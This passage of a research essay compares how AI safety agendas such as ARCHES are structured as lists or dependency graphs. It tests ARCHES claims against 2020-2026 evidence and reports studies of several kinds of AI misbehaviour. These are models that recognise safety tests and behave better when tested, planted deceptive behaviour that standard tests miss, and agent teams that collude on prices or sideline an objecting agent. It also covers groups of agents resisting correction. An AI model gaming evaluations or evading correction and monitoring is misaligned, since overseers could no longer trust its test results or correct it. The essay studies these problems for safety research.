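Different headings can also hide that two documents describe the same problem. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger discuss a program that explained its image classifications in ordinary language, though its explanations did not always match how it had reached its decisions. They warn that rewarding explanations for being convincing would train a system to deceive people whenever it was wrong. In the 2021 list, Hendrycks and colleagues report that language models invented fluent explanations and gave different ones when asked again. ARCHES treats this as a transparency problem and the 2021 list as an honesty problem, so two research groups could work on it without noticing each other.

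Interpretability is prominent in ARCHES, but its arrows there mean only that it helps with downstream problems, not that it is a strict prerequisite for them. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". If that is right, a strict arrow from interpretability to alignment would be wrong, but the arrows in ARCHES would still be valid.

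Critch and Krueger also warn that better interpretability tools could let engineers build more complex systems than they otherwise could, and that the tools might then fail on the most powerful of those systems. This risk is easy to miss when interpretability is treated only as a monitoring tool.

### Calibration and who acts on it

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it says it is 90% sure, it should be right about 90% of the time. The documents describe the same property but put it in different places, partly because they focus on different users.

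Ortega and Maini include uncertainty estimates under robustness, where a system can use them to act cautiously and avoid failures. In the 2021 list, the users are human monitors, who need to know when to trust a system and when to override it. Critch and Krueger put calibration under comprehension and say that it can be seen as a subproblem of transparency, but the directions they expect it to help are mostly about control and oversight:

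- A corrigible system could recognise that it needs repair or shutdown (Direction 10).
- A system could hand a decision to people when it doubts its own performance (Direction 11).
- A system in a hierarchy could save its questions for the cases where an answer would help most (Direction 17).

Although CSET otherwise uses the three categories from 2018, it has a separate brief on uncertainty in addition to those on robustness, interpretability and specification. This avoids having to choose a category for uncertainty, but doesn't show which other problems calibration would help with.

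Calibration alone is not enough for any of these uses. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, assigns 90% confidence to every answer, and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer with time to check 100 answers has no reason to choose one over another and will find about 10 mistakes. Suppose a second system assigns 99% confidence to 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 54% confidence to the other 200, of which 108 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated and also gets 900 right, but a reviewer who checks 100 of its less confident answers will find about 46 mistakes.

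This supports reading the arrows from calibration as marking helpful inputs. Critch and Krueger say that better calibration can improve oversight slightly if it leads to "better-than-random decisions" about what feedback to seek. Any result above 10 mistakes would count, so oversight can improve long before anyone solves calibration.

Calibration has a similar link to corrigibility. Carey found resistance to shutdown, which Critch and Krueger attribute to poor calibration about when to defer to a person. Better calibration would help with that failure, but it would not be needed for a switch that cuts the power regardless of what the system believes.

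Hendrycks and colleagues think calibration is hardest on data unlike the training data, which is also where robustness matters most. That is a good argument for the 2018 placement, but a funder who saw calibration listed only under robustness might not think to support it as part of work on shutdown.

### Coordination among systems and stakeholders

Seventeen of the 29 directions in ARCHES involve several AI systems, several stakeholders or both. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that using machine learning to help people cooperate "may emerge as a research area". They come closer to these problems when they discuss alignment, where they suggest learning the values of different stakeholders and building agents that balance many values, but they don't discuss how stakeholders who disagree could share control of a system.

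This problem is also hard to place in the 2018 categories for a deeper reason. If two operators want incompatible things, there are two ideal specifications, and no system can match both. Even if engineers wrote a faultless reward function for either operator, made the system robust and gave it a working off-switch, the operators would still disagree about what it should do.

Critch and Krueger organise their work around "delegation" instead of "alignment" partly because it is unclear what alignment with several people would mean. They think people may agree more easily on what counts as misaligned, since nearly everyone would reject some outcomes, such as human extinction.

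Even an off-switch becomes a different problem when several people oversee a system. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems might shut down only if every overseer agrees, and others if any one overseer asks. Suppose that there are five overseers and that each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging whether the system is faulty:

- If any one of them can stop the system, a healthy system has a 41% chance of a needless shutdown (1 − 0.9⁵).
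- If all five must agree, a faulty system has a 41% chance of staying on.

A majority vote would reduce both chances to below 1%, but only if the overseers' mistakes are independent. Critch and Krueger warn that institutions that govern AI together may fall into groupthink, in which case a majority could easily make the same mistake. The 2018 post puts interruption under assurance, which leaves no obvious place for the question of who may interrupt.

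ARCHES also contains a small graph that is separate from its grid. Before they turn to directions with several stakeholders, Critch and Krueger set out four objectives for that work:

- **Collaborative governance:** make it easier for different stakeholders to oversee AI together.
- **Shared control:** let rivals control a system jointly, so that they have less reason to race.
- **Less idiosyncratic risk-taking:** stop one group from taking risks that the others would reject.
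- **Existential safety systems:** build organisations or tools whose main job is to protect the public from extinction risks.

Collaborative governance helps with the other three objectives, shared control helps to reduce risk-taking, and less risk-taking helps existential safety systems. If these arrows were strict prerequisites, the objectives could only be pursued in the order listed. Most of the arrows are clearly helpful inputs, but the one from collaborative governance to shared control is closer to a deployment dependency. Critch and Krueger say that some progress on governance may be needed to keep companies that share control from colluding against the public.

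The 2021 list is meant to contain problems that are ready for research, and it leaves out coordination. ARCHES gives reasons to think that researchers knew how to begin working on coordination, so the lack of a starting point may not explain the omission. For example, it cites a result by Aaronson about two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions but have seen different evidence. They can bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information, which is about 100 bits for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01. Real committees don't reason ideally or start from the same assumptions, but researchers could try to relax those conditions.

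Scope is a more likely explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be machine learning researchers, so they concentrated on experimental work in that field and said that their section on systemic safety was not exhaustive. CSET similarly limited its overview, leaving out how to train operators and how to fit AI systems into existing networks.

### Turning ARCHES into a list

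Removing the arrows from ARCHES would leave 29 headings and no reason to work on some of them. The appendix to the 2021 list helps show this. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues mark which of four kinds of risk each of their twelve problems directly reduces: risks to individual systems, to the organisations that operate them, to society and its institutions, and to future versions of all three. Every problem is marked as directly reducing at least two of these kinds of risk.

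In a table like that, the five ARCHES directions with only instrumental value would have empty rows. A funder might then cut human belief inference but keep preference learning, which belief inference was supposed to help. A list could explain that dependence in its text, much as the 2021 paper mentions links between its own problems, but anyone who copied only the headings would lose the explanation.

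Merging directions into broader categories can also turn a simple path into a cycle. Self-indication uncertainty (20) helps with deference to humans (11), which helps with hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning (17). In the six-problem table, 20 and 17 both belong to coordination, while 11 belongs to interruption and corrigibility. The path therefore becomes a cycle between the two categories, although nothing in the original path prevents work from starting on 20.

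### Turning the lists into graphs

Drawing a graph of the 2021 list requires decisions that the list leaves open. Hendrycks and colleagues combine calibration and honesty in one problem, and say that work on honesty and on teaching models "to give the right impression" can help when models deceive people to win approval. It isn't clear whether that includes calibration. A model could state its confidence accurately on factual questions and still flatter its users, so an arrow from calibration to proxy gaming might be wrong. An arrow from the combined problem would hide this uncertainty, while splitting the problem in two would require deciding whether calibration gets its own arrow.

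The missing arrows are just as troublesome. A graph of the six problems with only the three arrows stated in 2021 would leave out 27 possible arrows, which fits badly with the authors' remark that their problems are interdependent. Their appendix has a diagram of connections, but it is meant to show how risks, hazards and goals are related, not what research has to come first.

Any arrow between the 2018 categories would add a dependency that Ortega and Maini do not state. Joining specification, robustness and assurance from left to right, for example, would suggest that interpretability research, which falls under assurance, should wait until systems are robust. That would be bad advice, since researchers can use interpretability to find out why a system is fragile.

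### Gaps in each document

The lists give a much better account of adversarial robustness than ARCHES does. ARCHES mentions it mainly to show why people need to understand AI systems. It cites an experiment by Su and colleagues on an image classifier with 86% accuracy. Changing a single pixel was enough to make the classifier mislabel 68% of the images, with an average confidence of 73% in the wrong answers. ARCHES concludes that machines fail in ways that surprise people, so people can't rely on comparisons with human thinking. It also cites work on proving that networks resist small changes to their inputs, but has no research direction aimed at making systems harder to fool.

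Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a research problem in its own right, and argue that the field has concentrated too much on changes too small for people to notice. Malicious software doesn't have to resemble a harmless program to get past a detector, and someone can try to evade a copyright filter by rotating the picture. They suggest defences that compare images from several cameras or adapt while in use.

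ARCHES leaves out adversarial robustness, so its graph also lacks any arrows that would start there. Critch and Krueger discuss systems that exploit flaws in their own objectives but don't connect this to adversarial examples, so the graph lacks the dependency that the 2021 paper states most strongly. It also lacks an arrow from adversarial robustness to calibration. If a system asks for human help only when its confidence is low, an attacker who can make it confident in a wrong answer may be able to prevent it from asking.

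Apart from coordination, the 2021 list is weakest on shutdown. It covers when people should override a system, how an anomaly could trigger a fail-safe, and how to discourage systems from trying to preserve themselves. It has little on how a person would safely take over a task that a system has half finished, which is the subject of Direction 9 in ARCHES. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which matches research agendas to the problems they could address, also has less on corrigibility than on values. It lists six agendas for corrigibility and 24 for specifying human values. These counts show where agendas are scarce, but not whether work on values would make corrigibility easier to achieve.

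Critch and Krueger acknowledge that they do not directly address how far users feel able to trust an AI system, a subject they credit Leike and colleagues with raising. They also propose no technical research for one of their nine types of risk, which is that people become unable to discuss extinction risk from AI sensibly, perhaps because the subject becomes politicised or sounds like science fiction. They suggest that social science might help with that risk.

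It would be unfair to read much into what the 2018 categories omit, such as coordination. According to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Ortega and Maini expected only that later posts on the blog would "broadly fit within the framework". That omission matters more when others use the same categories to describe AI safety as a whole.

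## Testing the stated order against events from 2020 to 2026

The lists of 2018 and 2021 have no stated order for events to contradict. ARCHES does, and what has happened since 2020 tests three of its claims:

- Research on comprehending AI systems helps research on instructing them.
- Companies may release many systems before anyone understands how they interact, and errors will follow.
- A system that can tell a safety test from real use can make the test worthless.

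Events can show that A was not a strict prerequisite for B, but they can rarely settle whether A helped, because we can't compare progress over the same period with and without A. A deployment dependency is a claim that B should not be deployed until A is ready, so deploying B early doesn't refute it. Failures that A would have prevented support the claim, while a long record of safe use without A is evidence against it.

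Commercial incentives could also explain the order of events. Companies tend to start with what they can sell soonest, so B may arrive before A only because nobody is paying for A.

These three cases cannot show which format is better. All three come from ARCHES and involve language models from a few companies, and hindsight influenced their selection. Three independent guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right, would all be right one time in eight. ARCHES is also more than 100 pages long, so a good record might reflect its length or its authors' judgement more than the arrows in its prerequisite graph.

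### Instruction without much comprehension

The main method of instructing language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had described it as a standard safety measure.

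Their survey finds that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, has lagged well behind what models can do. By mid-2024 researchers could extract recognisable features, such as concepts the model represents, from models with billions of parameters. Tracing how features combine to produce an answer takes much more computation. Preparing to use one method on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the largest models are still out of reach.

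Even careful explanations of small networks have needed revision, so claims about a large commercial model deserve more caution. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of how networks learn a type of exactly defined mathematical operation. A second team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and offered another, and a third team found both incomplete in 2025.

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception. If such a mechanism existed and was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the team would have had a 70% chance of missing it. In practice, nobody can yet measure what percentage of a model's computations a team has examined.

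Companies trained and sold models that followed ordinary requests while researchers understood little about how those models worked internally. Interpretability is therefore not a strict prerequisite for instruction good enough for a commercial product. It could still be a prerequisite for instruction that holds up in every situation, because nobody has achieved that with or without interpretability.

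The lag did limit confidence in the result. Barez and colleagues warn that training on human feedback is not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has others. They cite research on models with planted deceptive behaviour that standard tests failed to reveal. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected this behaviour from the models' internal activity, which provided evidence that the models' visible behaviour did not.

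This supports a deployment dependency, at least where an undetected failure would be serious. Barez and colleagues divide the work similarly: interpretability helps verify and control a model's behaviour, while training on feedback specifies what that behaviour should be. They would generally let developers deploy a system once it meets clearly defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses, because waiting for full understanding would postpone benefits and reduce the feedback developers get from real use.

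Critch and Krueger were stricter about powerful systems, which they wanted developers to understand before release. But they thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten human survival, so releasing an early chatbot did not break their rule. The two positions differ mainly over which systems count as high-stakes.

The evidence that comprehension helps with instruction is weaker. Barez and colleagues credit safety training, including some methods that draw on interpretability, with making models much easier to control. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it less likely to abandon sound medical advice when a patient objects, but these adjustments often work less well on related tasks. Automated auditors given current tools for reading a model's internal activity did not clearly outperform those that only observed its behaviour.

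Comprehension in ARCHES also covers more than interpretability. Developers in 2022 knew little about how their models worked, but they could learn something from tests about what the models would do. They had some comprehension of the models they instructed, so the case is stronger evidence about interpretability than about the whole comprehension column.

Incentives can explain the order of events without any logical dependence. Customers will pay for a chatbot that nobody can explain, but not for one that ignores their requests. Companies therefore had good reason to work on instruction first, even if a few years of interpretability research would have made that work easier, so the timing is poor evidence about whether comprehension helps. It is still evidence against a strict prerequisite, because if instruction required comprehension, companies could not have achieved it first, however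 much they spent.

### Many agents before their interactions were understood

In ARCHES's diagram of research and deployment, progress on single systems leads to the release of many systems, followed by errors that nobody planned for. The second step, release, has happened. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quoted a researcher who said that companies were "rapidly deploying multi-agent systems where AI monitors AI". *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks.

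Understanding has not kept pace. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls for more research to gather solid empirical evidence on how such agents interact. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation looked for tests of interacting agents in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anderson found only one such test in use, apart from some basic tests in the card for one Anthropic model.

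The best measurement of the resulting errors comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, the agents advised a business on a problem that a real company had allegedly solved by breaking the law, such as how a bank could make more profit from loans. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

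On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the ethics score measured how closely a proposal followed the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a seven-point scale. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but a difference of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

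The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow task, such as a financial projection, tended to ignore ethical limits that a single agent considered because it had to address the whole problem. When one agent did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped including it. Reviewers did not reliably help. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation even though its own design was more balanced.

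Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The upgrade removed more than 90% of the gap in two settings and none of it in the third, where single agents and teams improved by the same amount. This is close to what Critch and Krueger meant by "benefit but not subsume". Better single systems can make better teams, but a developer can't rely on this. Where the gap closed, the teams also lost most of their business advantage, so they may have begun to behave more like single agents.

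The result may not apply to every company's models. The two OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. One scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and the other had trouble following the instructions for working with other agents.

Shen's teams worked for one client, which makes them a single/multi case. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes experiments closer to the multi/multi case in ARCHES's diagram, because the agents had separate goals:

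- Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices through the public listings.
- Agents that shared a limited computer system flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.
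- Three agents received incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, and none knew at first that the others existed. They began to disrupt one another's work.

In the third experiment, 98% of runs with one of the newest models ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never reached a settlement. Newer models were better at ending the conflict, though some shut the others out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents produces coordination by itself.

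Another of its experiments shows how a group can lose an ability that a single agent has. Four agents had to choose between two options, and each held some facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups using the best model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

Other work has similar findings. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. About 37% of the failures came from breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or missing information. These were mostly failures to complete the task, not safety failures. *EAIR* (2026) cites a study which found that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent 15 group-level risks, including collusion and conformity.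 Anderson describes real incidents in which agents coordinated in ways their developers had not approved.

The evidence supports a deployment dependency, in which the release of interacting systems depends on earlier research on interaction, but the support is partial because most of the failures occurred in experiments and none came near the scale that Critch and Krueger feared. Tests of single agents can't replace the missing research. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) points out that each agent can pursue its own objective correctly while the group causes harm, for example by exhausting a shared energy reserve.

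The same problem affects shutdown. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that each agent in a group can accept correction while the group as a whole does not. Researchers now have a way to start on single/multi control, the one cell for which ARCHES had no research direction.

In research, the arrow from single systems to many mostly marks a helpful input rather than a strict prerequisite. Critch and Krueger could already cite a mathematical framework from 2002 for agents with a common goal, and experiments from 2016 in which agents learned to communicate. Only research on teams of capable language-model agents had to wait until such agents existed.

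ARCHES itself partly explains this claim by incentives. Its multiplicity thesis holds that the owners of a powerful system will want to copy and sell it. Anthropic likewise calls the growth of interaction between agents "hard to slow" and expects some institutions to use only agents where they are faster or cheaper than people. Incentives explain why release came first, and the experiments show some of the consequences.

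The research may have lagged because it needed results on single systems that arrived late, or because few people were paid to do it. *Draining the Energy Commons* notes that safety research has traditionally looked for failures within a single agent, and that the main training methods also target individual models. If the obstacle was a lack of money and attention, a funder in 2020 could have narrowed the gap without waiting for better single systems, as Critch wanted.

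### Tests that models can recognise

The third claim comes from ARCHES's warning about self-indication uncertainty (Direction 20). The problem was hypothetical in 2020, but researchers have since measured how well models can tell tests from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three companies' closed model families.

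These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether the answer changes their behaviour. The records of real use also came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's traffic. And the models reacted partly to style. Which model had written a record of real use explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed.

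There is separate evidence that models raise the question of whether they are being tested without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of mentioning being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with being tested. Recognising a test can therefore affect behaviour in at least some models.

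For example, suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of situations of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of the tests of such situations and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in the tests would be only 1%. An evaluator who did not know how many tests the model had recognised could not work out the true rate from the results.

At least one evaluator has faced this problem in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator could not rely on the results.

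This is a deployment dependency. Developers can learn from tests even if a model recognises some of them, but before they use the results to justify a release, they need reason to believe that recognition did not change the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues similarly say that any safety case built on recognisable tests must allow for such a change. The dependency is not a strict prerequisite for testing in general, because a model might recognise a test and behave as usual. Evaluators could also build tests from real conversations, as OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, or examine the model's internal activity.

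That last option changes the answer to the first historical test. When companies released models that they could not explain, they relied largely on behavioural tests. At that time, either interpretability or behavioural tests could provide confidence in a model. As models get better at recognising tests, behavioural tests become less reliable and developers need interpretability more, although the relation between comprehension and instruction has not changed. Interpretability may not stay reliable either, since Barez and colleagues warn that capable models could learn to hide information from the tools that inspect them.

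Neither list's headings could have shown this link. The 2018 categories put testing under assurance and treat a system that behaves well only when watched as a specification problem, with no way to connect the two. The 2021 paper comes closer by mentioning agents that hide deception from monitors, but that remark appears only in the text.

The arrows in ARCHES don't show the link either. None of its 29 directions is safety testing, and the arrows from Direction 20 mark only the research that Direction 20 would help. The warning appears under "Consideration of side effects", a heading that Critch and Krueger repeat for each direction. A flat list could include the same heading under every entry, so this success is evidence for asking what could go wrong with each piece of research, not for drawing arrows.

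The ability did not need a dedicated project. Li and colleagues cite work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya in which OpenAI's model o3, after training that aimed only to make it more capable, began to reason about how it was being assessed. An arrow might even have misled a funder into thinking that the danger came from research on Direction 20 and could be avoided by not paying for that research.

Incentives also help explain this. Developers make models more capable because customers want capable models, and the ability to recognise tests develops along with other capabilities. Standard tests are also cheap to run and easy to compare across models, while realistic ones cost more. Better-funded tests could restore much of the lost confidence if cost is the main obstacle, but only for a while if recognition keeps improving with general ability. The higher scores of newer models fit the explanation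 based on general ability better, but they don't rule out cost as the main obstacle, because Li and colleagues did not measure how much harder more expensive tests would be to recognise.

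## Choosing a format and writing dependencies into an agenda

We can't tell from the events of 2020 to 2026 which format is better, but the ways people have used these documents give some guidance. People have used the flat categories mainly to count papers, plan courses and invite grant applications, none of which requires showing how the categories depend on one another.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) estimated how much safety research there was. CSET had already grouped scientific papers into clusters by their citations of one another. Toner and Acharya drew partly on Ortega and Maini's post to choose three categories: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people. They found 42 candidate clusters by keyword, screened them by hand and kept eight. These held 15,197 papers, with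 6,154 in robustness, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning. Clusters made up mostly of AI research held more than 1.9 million papers, so safety may have accounted for less than 1% of the field.

Dependency arrows would not have changed this count, but they would help readers interpret it. Most of the robustness papers were about adversarial examples, and Toner and Acharya wondered whether the topic's prestige had led researchers to neglect related problems. The answer depends partly on how much other work needs networks that are hard to fool. On the 2021 list, parts of three other categories need such networks.

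The course *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* used the 2021 categories. Hendrycks designed the eight-week programme for people who already knew deep learning and added a fifth topic, the conceptual foundations of existential risk. A teacher has to put topics in some order, but the order only has to suit the students, so a class can move on to monitoring while robustness remains unsolved.

Four categories are too broad for some other purposes. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, calls the 2021 paper a "roadmap" on its web page *AI Safety Research*, but labels its own papers mostly with narrower terms, such as transparency, machine ethics, unlearning and forecasting. Of the four categories, only robustness appears among the labels.

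Funding calls also work well as lists. UK AISI orders the sections of its call roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and welcomes projects on its questions even if they don't address a problem it outlines. Under *Probabilistic Methods*, a statistician will find work on estimating the chance of rare but dangerous behaviour alongside work on systems that track their own uncertainty. A laboratory about to release a system might need the first much sooner than the second, but a heading based on technique doesn't show that.

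Lists of existing research also tend to omit problems that nobody knows how to approach, some of which may be prerequisites. Arb Research, which surveyed the field in 2025, tried to include early-stage work but admitted that it had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody could already write a paper on.

### What readers took from ARCHES

Early summaries of ARCHES included few of its arrows between research directions. CHAI (2020), the research centre where Critch worked, announced in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* that the report would explain how its 29 directions "interrelate". The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's weekly digest of research, covered the introduction and the categories but left out the directions because including them would have made the summary too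 long.

A longer summary on LessWrong, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, describes all 29 directions. Its author explains the heading "Instrumental motivation" but leaves out nearly all the links that Critch and Krueger list under it. For example, the entry on belief inference doesn't mention preference learning. Direction 21, on private committee discussions, is the only one cited by number in another direction's entry, and that is because it conflicts with Direction 22. Two summaries are a small sample, but they suggest that authors should state important dependencies in the opening summary rather than rely on readers to collect them from more than 100 pages.

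Shah later considered which problems to prioritise, and again did without arrows. In an issue about Critch's podcast interview, Rohin Shah called single/single alignment an important subproblem of keeping humanity safe in a world of many people and many AI systems. Shah then compared it with the problems that arise only in such a world:

- **Importance:** Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 10%, if nobody concerned with the long-term future intervened, and was inclined to give the other problems similar importance.
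- **Neglectedness:** Within the effective altruism movement, perhaps 10 to 100 times as much effort was going into alignment.
- **Tractability:** Shah expected a unit of work on alignment to go further.

Shah ended up "pretty uncertain" which to recommend to people with technical skills. The dependency could have affected this comparison, because alignment deserves some extra credit if progress on it also helps with the other problems. Critch would reduce that credit, because progress on alignment also leads to powerful systems being released sooner.

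Replying to Shah's newsletter as an author of ARCHES, Krueger disagreed with Critch's forecast that companies will solve single/single alignment for profit. Krueger did not think economic incentives would get it solved "well-enough, soon enough". Two people can therefore agree on every arrow in the grid but differ on what to fund, because they disagree about whether an upstream problem will be solved anyway.

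Critch followed ARCHES with a list of scores for ten research areas. The list was for students and researchers considering a new area, and separate scores suit someone who has to pick one. Critch also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and forecast a score for 2030. Interpretability and accountability both score 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but interpretability's neglect score falls from 8 in 2015 to 6 in 2020 and a forecast 2 in 2030, while accountability's falls from 8 to 7 to 5. The arrows in ARCHES have no dates, so a newcomer can't tell from them that an area may soon be crowded.

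The text of the list gives some of the order and timing that its scores can't show. In the entry on side effects, Critch thinks it makes sense to study accidents first, then harm that one party causes to outsiders, and then harm that several parties cause together, because each is harder than the last. But harm is easier to punish legally when one party is responsible. Once products are good enough to meet the legal standard for such harm, Critch expects harm with several causes to become urgent very quickly.

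### Formats between a list and a graph

A full graph takes a lot of work, and an author can often state the most important dependencies more simply. For an agenda built around one method, a short list of assumptions may be enough. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training a model to predict what a user would reward, then using its predictions to train an agent. They based the proposal on two assumptions:

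1. A system can learn what users want accurately enough.
2. For many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

The first assumption allows a learned reward model to replace a hand-written objective. Leike and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, since a designer could in theory reward the agent only when its entire history is acceptable. They don't show how to find such a function, so they still have to assume a system can learn one.

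The second assumption allows users to train agents for tasks they couldn't do themselves. It also supports a recursive version of the method, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people judge harder ones. If the assumption is false, a team might still be able to train agents for tasks that users already know how to do.

Leike and colleagues also say where the second assumption fails. Suppose a user asks an agent whether a bridge is safe, and the agent says yes. Judging that answer may be as hard as working it out. If the agent also has to explain its answer, the user can check the explanation, which is usually easier than producing one.

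A funder can see from these two assumptions which finding would undermine which part of the plan. It is harder to see what other research the assumptions depend on. For example, Leike and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial inputs can fool learned models but do not make robustness a third assumption.

A decomposition tree provides more detail. To build one, a researcher starts with a conclusion, splits it into the claims needed to support it, and keeps splitting until each branch ends in evidence or an open problem. UK AISI plans its alignment research this way. It turns each proposal into a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and leaves gaps for future research to fill. Pfau (2025) described in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* how this lets the team work on the subproblems in parallel.

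*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its argument that the agent would not sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results, uses the four claims in UK AISI's plan for debate. The table shows in simplified form what each claim depends on.

| Claim | What the claim rests on |
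|---|---|
| Training taught the systems to play the debate game well | The systems did not avoid strategies that would have earned high rewards |
| Good play means mostly honest answers | A system can't win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and human judges reward correct answers reliably enough |
| Answers stay honest after release | Developers keep training the agent during use, in a low-stakes setting |
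| The remaining errors are tolerable | The setting is low-stakes |

The argument needs all four claims, but some branches lower in the tree are alternatives. Buhl and colleagues suggest six ways to look for evidence that the systems did not avoid rewarding strategies, and one good method might be enough. They say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this kind, so a funder can see an important gap in the argument.

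Buhl and colleagues define a setting as low-stakes if ρ × *k* is small compared with the total value at stake. Here ρ is the most a single decision can lose, and *k* is the delay before retraining, which can be counted in decisions. If each decision can lose at most $100 and developers retrain the agent every 500 decisions, bad decisions can lose up to $50,000 between retrainings, which is 0.5% of the value of a $10 million project. If one decision could lose the whole $10 million, more frequent retraining would not make the setting low-stakes.

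In a tree, each item belongs to only one branch, so an author has to repeat any condition that two branches share. This is a small nuisance when there is only one such condition, but when there are many, readers may mistake the repeats for separate conditions, and a graph becomes worth the extra work. A tree also covers only one proposal. Buhl and colleagues think their argument could be adapted to better versions of debate, but a developer who chose a very different method would need a new tree.

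An agenda for a whole field can use cross-references instead. Bengio and colleagues keep their four research areas but add an index of seven policy problems, such as cyber attacks and the safety of models that anyone can download. Under each problem, they list the research it needs and the sections that discuss it. For biological and chemical weapons, the list includes studies of how much a model helps an attacker, filters for training data, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

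Readers can use the section numbers to find research that many of the policy problems share. Research on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem appears under six of the seven problems, and system evaluations appear under five. The index doesn't show whether either kind of research depends on the other.

Bengio and colleagues state some dependencies in their text. Their glossary says that assurance "requires appropriate specification, validation, design, implementation and verification", and elsewhere they say that risk assessment "informs" how developers build and control systems. "Requires" suggests a strict prerequisite, while "informs" suggests a helpful input. An author can make this distinction in an ordinary list without drawing a graph.

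The index also shows where research isn't the main obstacle. Bengio and colleagues consider the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images fairly mature. The main gaps are common standards, wider adoption of existing methods, and safeguards that people can't easily remove. A graph of only research problems would leave out standards and adoption, so a funder who relied on it might pay for more research while existing methods went unused.

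### Building the graph

A full graph is most useful when several problems rely on the same few results, or when one dead end could block several projects. Four of the priorities that Bengio and colleagues list under loss of control make a small example:

- Tests: evaluate models in ways that work even if the models can tell that they are being tested.
- Reasoning: keep a model's written step-by-step reasoning honest and readable.
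- Overseers: verify that AI systems that supervise other AI systems are trustworthy.
- Red lines: define clear limits for abilities and tendencies that could undermine human control.

The first step is to define when each problem counts as solved. If Tests is solved when failure rates in tests match those in real use, researchers could solve it before anyone agreed on a red line. But if Tests is solved only when the results show whether a model has crossed a red line, Red lines becomes a strict prerequisite.

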